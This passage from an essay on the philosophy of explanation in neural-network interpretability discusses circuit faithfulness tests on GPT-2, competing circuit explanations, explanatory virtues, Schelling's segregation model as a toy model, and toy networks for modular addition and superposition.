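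Further testing exposed the problem in that case, but it might not if the misleading feature were the patient's position during the X-ray and sick patients everywhere were positioned differently from healthy ones. A network that relied on position would then make the same predictions as one that relied on signs of disease. To tell them apart, researchers would have to alter the images or find a ward that X-rays everyone in the same position. Either way, they would need knowledge of the disease or the patients that they could not have learned from the network or its explanation.

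Oh and Jin therefore reject the strong reading. The weak one allows us to claim *objectual understanding*, a grasp of how things in some domain are connected that may not include an explanation of why. We can say which features the model uses and that they are reliably associated with the outcome. We can also propose a mechanism that would account for this association, but we can't claim it is the real one. Even as a hypothesis, the mechanism needs support from existing theory or from systems that scientists already understand, or at least some way to test it on the phenomenon itself.

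A simpler surrogate doesn't provide this support. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, had already denied that a model's complexity is what limits our understanding. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, likewise thinks we can understand a model somewhat without understanding the phenomenon it models any better. He suggests using explanation methods to find which variables the model has learned, then building a separate, explanatory model that matches its predictions. Physicists have begun to do this by comparing a network's decisions with those based on variables suggested by physics, though mostly on data they already understand well.

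## Is the smallest working circuit the explanation?

Researchers who can see inside a network can study its parts directly instead of fitting a new model to its outputs. They can look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that they claim carries out a particular behaviour. If a small part can produce the behaviour by itself, it might seem to explain the behaviour and make the rest of the network irrelevant detail.

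### Three tests for a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", just as it was "Juana" in the sentence about the mango. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. It has 144 *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier words in a text to later ones, and the proposed circuit uses 26 of them. Its main steps are:

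1. One group of heads detects that "John" occurs twice.
2. A second group uses this to steer a third group away from "John".
3. The third group, the *name movers*, copies the remaining name to the output.

To see what the circuit could do alone, Wang and colleagues *knocked out* the other heads. They replaced each head's activation with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average still shows where a name appears, but not which name it is. They then measured how far the score for the right name exceeded the score for the wrong one. The average of this difference, written F, was F(M) = 3.56 for the full network M.

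They proposed three tests for a circuit C:

- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- *Completeness*: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. If we knock out the same heads in the network and in the circuit, the two should still perform alike.
- *Minimality*: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of its other heads for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large. Once K is gone, losing v as well should make a difference.

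Faithfulness in this sense is narrower than faithfulness to how a network produces its output, because it compares only the results.

The circuit's F was 0.46 lower than the network's, so it recovered 87% of the performance. Every head passed the minimality test, although for some the difference was only about 1% of F(M). Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads can form about 67 million sets. The gap between the circuit and the network was small when Wang and colleagues knocked out random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for sets that would maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of F(M), so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

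### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues were surprised that knocking out all three name movers lowered F by only 5%. Other heads had taken over their function. They selected eight of these heads and called them *backup name movers*. They guess that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards it for working without them.

When a network has backups, its smallest working circuit is a poor guide to how it works. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two identical routes from input to output, A and B, either of which is enough on its own. We can add a component D that does nothing.

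| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no, since the network still works without A | yes |
| B | yes | no, since the network still works without B | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes, since each part of A matters once B is gone, and vice versa |
| A, B and D | yes | yes | no, since D never matters |

A and B tie as the smallest faithful circuits, and each omits half of what the network uses. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 when they also tested a simpler circuit with 13 heads and no backups. Its F differed from the network's by only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it was at least as good as the circuit twice its size. But it did much worse on completeness when they knocked out random sets or whole groups of heads.

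Minimality resembles the demand that an explanation cite no more than enough, but it concerns which components to include, whereas proportionality concerns how precisely to describe a cause. Someone could name the right 26 heads and still describe them too specifically, by listing their activations, or too generally, by saying that they move information around. Completeness resembles Franklin-Hall's exhaustivity but is less demanding, because a complete circuit has to include only what this network uses for these sentences, not every possible way of arriving at "Mary".

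The standards differ more in how they treat redundancy. A backup head is like Billy, who would have broken the window if Suzy hadn't. The minimality test lets us remove other heads first, so it works much like Strevens's solution to preemption, which requires a cause to be non-redundant in only one sufficient set. But Strevens would not count Billy as a cause of the breaking, since Billy never threw, whereas the minimality test would include him because he makes a difference once Suzy is removed.

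Whether that is a fault depends on what we want to explain. If we ask why the network wrote "Mary" rather than "John" on one occasion, the name movers may be nearly enough. If we ask why it still writes "Mary" after someone has disabled the name movers, we need the backup heads. The distinction isn't sharp in GPT-2, since some backup heads already contributed slightly while the name movers were working.

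### What later tests changed

*Interpretability in the Wild* specified the circuit as a set of connections between components, but tested it by knocking out whole components. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the circuit's faithfulness score is highly sensitive to such choices. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits in other language models in two ways. They first kept only the circuit's own connections, then kept every outgoing connection from any component where a circuit connection starts. The second method raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a high score may depend partly on connections that the explanation doesn't mention.

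Faithfulness scores also depend on which sentences are used. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2 for seven variants of the name task. Each circuit scored between −0.85 and 0.40 for faithfulness on the variant used to find it, where 1 usually means matching the full model. On ordinary sentences about two people, the circuit found on those sentences scored only 0.07, while a circuit found on a variant labelled "letter" scored 0.42. These results make it risky to speak of "the" circuit for a task, although none of these circuits is the one that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand.

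Another test is to run everything *outside* the circuit. In the network with two routes, this would show that A leaves something out, because B would do the task perfectly. *Query Circuits* (2025) uses this to test whether a circuit is necessary, and finds that the leftover parts do badly, as expected if the circuit is necessary. The evidence is fairly weak. On two sets of exam questions, the leftovers scored about 0.1 to 0.2, but so did random circuits, so a low score may show only that a collection of connections doesn't work by itself.

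*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found problems with circuits at two levels of detail in five newer language models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to it, because they consisted largely of the same blocks whatever the model was doing. Circuits made of single units were specific to the task but varied from example to example. Citing whole blocks is a little like saying that Sophie pecked because the target was coloured, while citing single units is more like naming the exact shade, which varies from one target to the next.

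### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Networks such as GPT-2 are too large for anyone to check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore trained very small networks on simple logical functions. One function was "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could list all its circuits and run each one separately.

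One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logical operations, such as "x or y". A circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. One unit can have several interpretations. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, a unit with activation h = x + y can be read as "x or y" if both 1 and 2 count as true, or as "x and y" if only 2 does.

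| x | y | h | "x or y" | "x and y" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unit computes "x or y" if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and "x and y" if we set the threshold at 1.5. Each choice also has to fit the labels in the next layer, which rules out some combinations but leaves many. This problem differs from the one Sutter and colleagues raised, because setting a threshold between two activations doesn't require a complicated mapping.

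Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

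We can't solve this by choosing the smallest circuit. Several may tie for smallest, as A and B did. Even if one is the smallest, Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation.

### Does it matter if there are several?

One reply is that different explanations can serve different purposes. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour needs to know which parts to change, while someone who wants to predict mistakes needs to know which sentences cause trouble. Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of the same thing for this reason. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the method of simplification fixed, so differences in purpose don't explain why their explanations differ. They do allow a more pragmatic version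 of the reply, that any explanation is acceptable if it lets us predict and control the network.

Some of these explanations may also be compatible. "The unit is above 0.5 whenever x or y is 1" and "the unit is above 1.5 whenever both are 1" are both true of the same unit, just as Sophie's target is both red and scarlet. Méloux and colleagues count them as incompatible because the two descriptions give the unit different roles in the calculation. That is fair if each is meant to be a complete explanation, but "the unit adds x and y" is more informative than either. Their search covered only logical operations, so it couldn't find this explanation.

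Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that belong to at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. Circuits with a low overlap may still work the same way.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model that has read "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". They kept the task the same but varied how common the copied words, or pieces of words, had been in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The circuits looked specialized, and those for rare words were larger. Yet connections found only in circuits for one word frequency also helped with the others. In all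 but the smallest model, a core of connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Because this percentage is relative to the circuits, it doesn't measure how much of the full model's behaviour they leave out.

As a check, they trained small networks to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference. So the tests could have found specialization in the language models if it had been large enough and at the level of connections between components. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This is sensible if the runs differ by accident, but if a network has two complete routes and each run finds only one, it could discard the less common route. Their result also doesn't show that Méloux and colleagues' rival algorithms are the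 same algorithm.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that training builds structures inside a network, and that the ideal explanation of the network's behaviour describes how these structures turn inputs into outputs. They hold that this explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues' results don't refute that, because a unique explanation might exist even if current tests can't identify it.

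On their account, an explanation in mechanistic interpretability has to meet four conditions:

- *Model-level*: it concerns the network itself, not a larger system that includes, say, a search tool.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that are really in the network.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it traces the steps from input to output without gaps.
- *Falsifiable*: it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

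The second condition excludes much of what Batterman, Rice and Fleisher defend. A linear surrogate for a lender's model may be useful, but its coefficients aren't parts of that model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with ones that use idealizations to aid understanding, so a caricature wouldn't qualify even if someone had shown that the omitted details were irrelevant.

They also distinguish matching a network's outputs from *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires the explanation to match the network's activations at each stage. By this standard, "the unit adds x and y" is better than "x or y", because it predicts the activation of 2. But they think how close the match should be depends on the purpose, since someone who needs a guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer it roughly.

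### Accurate but not good

Meeting the four conditions isn't enough to make an explanation good. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups that studied the same model on the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both seemed valid. To help choose between such explanations, the paper lists virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science, including accuracy, precision, simplicity, *unification* (covering many observations with one account), *fruitfulness* (success with new data) and appeal to general laws. An explanation should also be *hard to vary*, meaning that changing its details makes it worse.

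They apply the list to a record of every operation a network performs on an input, like the printout for the photograph labelled "cat". The record is causal, accurate, precise and falsifiable, and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. Its main failing is that it isn't simple. It also treats each input separately, contains no general laws, and isn't hard to vary, since small changes to single weights usually make little difference to the network's performance.

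This verdict is right, but it doesn't fit well with their view that a virtue is a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. The record of operations is certainly true, so its complexity can't be evidence against it. If complexity still makes it a bad explanation, simplicity must matter for some other reason, such as helping people understand. That brings back Weslake's question of whether a being with unlimited ability to calculate would have any reason to prefer the shorter account.

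Their assessments of the main methods are mixed.

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| grouping similar inputs or activations | simplifies, makes testable predictions | gives no causal steps, may not generalize well |
| sparse autoencoders | accurate, testable, use one set of features for many inputs | some features barely affect the output, so they are easy to vary |
| circuits | causal, testable by intervention | rarely connect different tasks or appeal to general laws |
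| compact proofs | reward both accuracy and simplicity | not yet workable for much larger models |

Researchers can use *compact proofs* to evaluate explanations that other methods have produced. They use the explanation to prove that a network is right at least a certain share of the time, and a better explanation allows a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. For example, network A adds three digits by first computing S = x + y. Without an explanation, we would have to check all 1,000 combinations of digits. If we know that the network computes S first, we can check the first unit on 100 pairs, the second unit on 10 digits, and the output on the 190 combinations of S and z. These 300 checks give an equally strong guarantee.

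Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend that researchers agree on a measure of simplicity, look for parts that explain several tasks at once, and develop general principles about neural networks. Agreeing on a measure is hard because there are several reasonable options, and the choice can change which explanation we prefer. We could count the things an explanation mentions, count the bits needed to write it down, or measure the length of the shortest program that would generate it. For example, researchers avoided some unwanted feature splitting when they judged sparse autoencoders by description length instead of the number of active features.

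### When simplicity and accuracy conflict

The framework includes a formula that combines the two virtues. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy of E) − (complexity of E)

where the accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data. We can try this on the network that adds two digits correctly except that it gives 17 for 9 + 9. Suppose each explanation gives a probability of 0.99 to the total it predicts and divides the rest equally among the other 18 totals. If the data contain every pair of digits once, adding the exception to plain addition raises the log of the accuracy by 10.8 bits. Describing the exception also takes about 10.8 bits, 6.6 to say which pair it concerns and 4.2 to say which wrong total the network gives. The gain and the cost almost exactly cancel.

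If every pair occurs twice, the gain doubles to 21.6 bits while the penalty for including the exception stays the same, so including it scores better under the formula. The network hasn't changed, though, and it was bound to repeat its mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer plain addition because further training might correct the error, but the formula doesn't include that reason. It could count under fruitfulness, but then we would have to decide how much weight to give fruitfulness.

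Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but they don't assign them weights. They accept that virtues can conflict and that researchers may weigh them differently for different purposes. They advise looking for explanations that nobody can make simpler without losing accuracy, or more accurate without adding complexity. This rules out any explanation that is worse than another in both respects, but leaves researchers without a way to choose among the rest.

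It also leaves open what an explanation has to be accurate about. If we count only GPT-2's normal outputs, the circuit with 13 heads is simpler and matches the network more closely than the one with 26, so we should discard the larger one. If we also count what happens when we knock out the name movers, the smaller circuit gives the wrong answer, and the backups are worth including.

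## What can a toy model teach about systems it does not resemble?

It isn't obvious what we can learn about a network with billions of weights from networks as small as the ones Méloux and colleagues studied. A *toy model* is a very simple, highly idealized system that people build to learn about a more complicated one. Unlike a surrogate, it is usually not fitted to its target's outputs, and often nobody has shown that the two belong to the same universality class. Philosophers have debated what we can learn from toy models mostly by discussing a model of where people choose to live.

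### Mild preferences and separated neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, scattered two kinds of token at random over a board of squares and left some squares empty. He then applied these rules:

1. A token's neighbours are the tokens on the squares around it, of which there are at most eight.
2. A token is content if at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind.
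3. A discontented token moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content.
4. The moves continue until every token is content.

We can work through a small board by hand. Dots mark the empty squares.

| Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X · X O | X X · O |
| 2 | X · · O | X · O O |
| 3 | X O O O | X · O O |
| 4 | X · X O | X X · O |

Three tokens are discontented at the start. The X in the third square of row 1 has only O neighbours, so it moves one square to the left. The O in the second square of row 3 has mostly X neighbours. The two empty squares next to it are no better, so it moves to the third square of row 2. Finally, the X in the third square of row 4 moves one square to the left, and every token is content. Before the moves, 53% of neighbours were of the same kind. Afterwards 89% are, although no token needed more than 50% to be content.

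Schelling got similar results on larger boards. On one with 138 tokens, the share of neighbours of the same kind rose from 53% to about 83% for the zeros and from 46% to about 80% for the stars. He also tried a line of 70 tokens. To stay put, each token needed at least half of its eight nearest neighbours to be like itself. The tokens ended up in six blocks, and 30 of them had no neighbours of the other kind.

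The separation comes from how the tokens move. Each token that leaves a mixed area may make others there discontented, and it joins a place where its own kind is already common. The preferences did not make separation inevitable, since every token would have been content if stars and zeros had alternated along the line.

In *Tipping and Residential Segregation*, Zhang studied a later version of the model in which everyone prefers a mixed neighbourhood, and still found complete segregation almost all the time. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Anttila-Hughes and Jamison, 2025) compares 54 variants of the rules and sorts them by how many sharp changes in the overall pattern occur as the settings vary. The variants fall into only three classes. Many details of the rules therefore make little difference in the model, but, as with the model of flocks, they may still matter in the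 real system.

Schelling did not claim to have explained segregation in American cities. He set aside organized discrimination and differences in income, and said his subject might rank third in importance as a matter of rights and fairness. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a short online note, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America came about.

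### Refuting a claim of necessity

If that is right, it is natural to ask what anyone learned from the model. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, answers that we learn from a model when it justifies a change in our confidence in some hypothesis about the world. His argument about Schelling runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people believed that racist preferences were necessary for residential segregation.
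2. In the model, segregation arises from a different preference, that of not being in the minority.
3. Nothing we know rules out that a process like the one in the model could take place.
4. We should therefore be less confident that racist preferences are necessary.

The conclusion is about what could cause segregation, so it doesn't require the board to resemble any particular city. A policymaker who assumed that reducing racism would be enough to end segregation would still have a reason to reconsider.

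Grüne-Yanoff also discusses the psychiatrist George Ainslie's model of self-control. Some researchers think people value a reward in inverse proportion to how long they have to wait for it, which would make them very impulsive. Yet most addicts eventually overcome their addiction, which seems to count against the theory. In Ainslie's model, people predict their own future choices, and these predictions affect what they choose now. People who do this could value rewards in the way the theory describes and still be only moderately impulsive. Ainslie admitted that controlled experiments cannot examine self-prediction, but his model still weakens the objection that the theory is incompatible with most addicts' recovery.

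### How much do we learn from the model itself?

Roberto Fumagalli argues in *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), and at greater length in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016), that we cannot learn about real systems from models with no link to them. His target is Grüne-Yanoff's use of "minimal model", which is stricter than Batterman and Rice's. In 2009 Grüne-Yanoff defined a minimal model as one that doesn't resemble the world, isn't constrained by natural laws and doesn't isolate any real factors. Fumagalli notes that Batterman and Rice allow some link between a model and the world, so his criticism does not directly apply to them.

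His main complaint is that nobody has said which properties of such a model would justify a change of belief. If a model has no connection to cities, it is hard to see why it should change our minds about them. We would need additional information about cities, and that information would then be at least part of what justifies the change.

Fumagalli also thinks the definition creates a dilemma. We can nearly always find some similarity between a model and its target, so perhaps no model is minimal in the strict sense. The claim that we learn from minimal models would then be empty. A looser definition would count a model as minimal if nobody has *established* that it resembles anything. But such a model may still resemble its target, so Fumagalli thinks this definition would make the question trivial.

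Schelling's model illustrates the problem. Grüne-Yanoff himself says that many real people prefer not to be in the minority, and that Schelling supported this with examples from restaurants, clubs and classrooms. This links the model to the world, and the argument would be much weaker without it. If nobody had ever minded being in a minority, the model would give a policymaker no reason to reconsider anything.

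Grüne-Yanoff accepts that we learn from the model only together with what we already know. He replies that this is also true of models that do resemble their targets, since all models help us draw inferences from information we already have. This seems right, since a mathematical proof also starts from premises we accept, and we still learn something from it. Schelling's readers already knew that people can dislike being in a minority and can move house, and they learned from his model that these facts could lead to nearly complete separation.

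The two sides also disagree about what kind of possibility is involved. In 2013 Grüne-Yanoff said it was mostly *epistemic* possibility. Something is possible in this sense if nothing we know or believe rules it out. This is easy to establish, but it partly reflects our ignorance, since the less we know about cities, the more is epistemically possible. An *objective* possibility depends on how the world is, not on what we know about it. Grüne-Yanoff and Ylwa Sjölin Wirling later argued that the dispute rests on confusing the two, and that minimal models can also support claims of objective possibility. In *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, Fumagalli answers that they cannot do so by themselves, though he allows that other highly idealized models can.

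The economist Robert Sugden proposes that a model shows something to be possible if it is *credible* in the way a realistic novel is. The novel's events are invented, but they fit together and could have happened. In *Is credibility a guide to possibility*, Sjölin Wirling (2021) objects that stories about impossible things can fit together just as well. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police use people who foresee crimes to arrest the culprits in advance. The story's coherence is no evidence that anyone could see the future.

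She concludes that credibility is evidence only when people judge it with the right background knowledge, and that nobody has yet specified what that knowledge is. Knowing the laws of physics isn't enough to judge Schelling's model, because nobody doubted that segregation without racism was *physically* possible. The question is whether it could happen among people and housing markets somewhat like ours, and social science has few reliable laws to help us answer it.

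The exact wording of the claim we want to refute therefore matters. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) treat language models as minimal models of human language. Some linguists hold that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without innate knowledge specific to language. If a language model learns a grammatical pattern without such knowledge, that counts against the claim that the knowledge is strictly necessary. But language models may train on thousands of times more words than a child hears, so a linguist can reply that the claim was about learning from a child's experience. A model trained on about as many words as a child hears would be a better test.

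Suzuki and Sugawara don't think current language models explain how people *actually* use language. For that, they say, a model would have to take the same type of input as people, predict their behaviour reasonably well, and have internal steps that correspond to those in the brain.

### Showing that a mechanism is possible

Unlike the tokens on Schelling's board, which only stand in for people, a small neural network is itself a neural network. If someone claims that no network trained in the usual way could do a certain thing, a single such network that does it refutes the claim, however small it is. The only evidence we need is a correct account of that network.

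The best-known example is a network that does *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do this on a "clock" with 113 hours. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network first memorized those pairs, and only much later began to get new ones right.

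They found that the network had learned to add by rotation. Let *p* be the number of hours, *a* and *b* the numbers to add, and *k* a whole number called the frequency. With w = 2πk/p, the algorithm is:

1. Represent *a* by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a point on a circle, and do the same for *b*.
2. Combine them to get the point for the sum, using
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
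   and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if *c* is right and less than 1 otherwise.
4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

For example, on a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 is 2.

| Possible answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
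| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores only 0.38 above the next best with one frequency, but 1.60 above it with two, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. On a clock with 113 hours, the margin for a single frequency is about 0.0015, so a network needs several. Nanda and colleagues' network used five, and deleting any one of them made its answers worse, while deleting all the other frequencies improved them. This is good evidence that they had found the right algorithm for this network. It refutes the idea that training could produce only memorization or rules too tangled for anyone to read.

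A second example concerns superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features **x** into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

**x**′ = ReLU(WᵀW**x** + **b**)

Here W is a table of weights, **b** is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the simplest case, there are two features and only one number, *h*, to store them in. The network could set h = x₁ − x₂ and read a positive *h* as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second. If only one feature is active, this recovers both values exactly. If the features are 0.6 and 0.5, *h* is 0.1, and the network reconstructs them as 0.1 and 0.

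Alternatively, it could store only the first feature and always guess the average for the second. The better choice depends on how often the features are active. Suppose each is active with probability *q*, independently of the other, and an active feature is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The average squared errors are q²/3 for sharing and q/3 − q²/4 for storing only the first.

| How often each feature is active | Error if they share | Error if only one is stored |
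|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 80% | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| always | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Sharing is better when each feature is active less than 4/7 (about 57%) of the time. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of change in trained networks. When a network had only two numbers to represent five features, it stored just the two most important ones if all five were always active. If the features were rarely active, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. So superposition is possible, and we can see when it would be useful to a network.

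### Showing that it is present in a large model

Researchers can study a toy network to learn what mechanism to look for in a large model. This is valuable because a large model has far too many parts to search without a hypothesis. But to show that the mechanism occurs in a particular large model, they have to test for it in that model, for example with interchange interventions.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, provide some evidence of this kind for addition. They studied three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights. The models represented a number partly by its position on several circles and partly by its size, which together form a kind of spiral. They changed these representations and found that the representations played a strong causal role in addition. They proposed that the models add by rotation, much as the toy network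 does.

The match isn't exact. Language models usually do ordinary addition, in which 60 + 60 is 120, not 7 as on the 113-hour clock, so circles alone would not be enough. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found that language models produce answers by combining many units that each follow a simple rule, such as responding when an answer lies in a certain range. This account and the one based on circles could both be partly true, since a model could use such units to carry out something close to a rotation. But the toy network had led people to expect a neater algorithm than Nikankin and colleagues found.

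Superposition is harder to test, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, in place of features. A language model has a vector, or list of numbers, for each token it can produce, and they measured how much these vectors overlap in several families of openly available models. They concluded that the models are in what they call strong superposition, where a model represents nearly all the features and their vectors overlap.

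Some overlap was unavoidable, because the smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 token vectors in only 768 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. It is more informative that the average squared overlap was close to what we would expect if the vectors were spread out evenly. But this result concerns only the last step of the model, so it doesn't show that the features in the middle layers, which sparse autoencoders are meant to find, are arranged the same way.

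### Showing that every network of some kind must have it

The most ambitious claim is that all networks of a certain kind will behave like the toy model. To support it, we need either successful examples from many networks that differ in ways that might matter, or a proof that those differences don't matter.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained many networks on a range of operations that includes modular addition. Another of these operations was combining rearrangements of five objects, of which there are 120. They proposed that the networks represent each rearrangement by a matrix (a table of numbers), multiply the matrices, and compare the result with each possible answer. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations. They found mixed evidence that networks learn the same solution. The networks all seemed to use this general method, but the sets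 of matrices they learned, and the order they learned them in, varied between training runs.

Other results made the picture less uniform. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that modest changes to a network's design or training settings could lead it to do modular addition in another way. Instead of rotating one point by the other, the network averages the two points. The average points in a direction that identifies the sum, because

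cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2)cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the sines follow the same pattern. The first cosine on the right is a drawback. If *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, it is close to zero and the average is near the centre, so it hardly points anywhere. The network then has to rely on its other frequencies. This makes the two algorithms easy to tell apart, because only the averaging network's confidence depends on the difference between *a* and *b*.

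For rearrangements, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed a rival to Chughtai and colleagues' account in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. In the rival account, units detect whether a rearrangement belongs to certain sets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then tried to unify the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They tested their explanation with compact proofs and could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects. That is impressive for a formal guarantee, but more than half of the networks lack that guarantee, even on a task this small.

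McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the differences disappear if we describe the networks more abstractly. On their view, rotating and averaging are both ways of combining several periodic signals that agree only on the right answer. They also predicted that the number of frequencies a deeper network needs would grow only with the logarithm of *p*, and their experiments supported this.

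So whether all these networks learn the same solution depends on how much detail the description has. The abstract description is a good fit for explaining why so many different networks need only a few frequencies, but it is too general to explain why one network and not another is less confident when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle.

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) also gives a partial proof. It shows that in an idealized network with one hidden layer, periodic functions give the largest possible gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. Theory suggests that training leads to the largest gap under certain conditions, and if it does, such a network has to use periodic functions. This is the closest that work on toy networks has come to the calculation that explains why fluids and magnets share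 their exponents. But the proof covers only one family of tasks, and does not show what a network must do when it learns to write English.

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls in a regular way as models get larger. Liu and colleagues propose that superposition is a main reason for this. If we pick two directions at random in a space with *m* dimensions, the square of their overlap is 1/*m* on average. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore halves the interference between features, and the loss that comes from this interference should halve too. In their toy networks, this happened for many different distributions of features, as long as superposition was strong. When superposition was weak, the loss followed a simple power law only if the frequencies of the features did.

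Liu and colleagues then checked real language models and found that the part of the loss that depends on size falls roughly as *m* to the power −0.9, close to the predicted −1. This is encouraging because the toy model's prediction could have turned out wrong. However, wider language models usually also have more layers, and either change could lower the loss. In the toy networks, they could vary superposition directly, by changing a training setting that controls the size of the weights, and watch how the loss responded, but for the language models, they compared models that other people had already trained.
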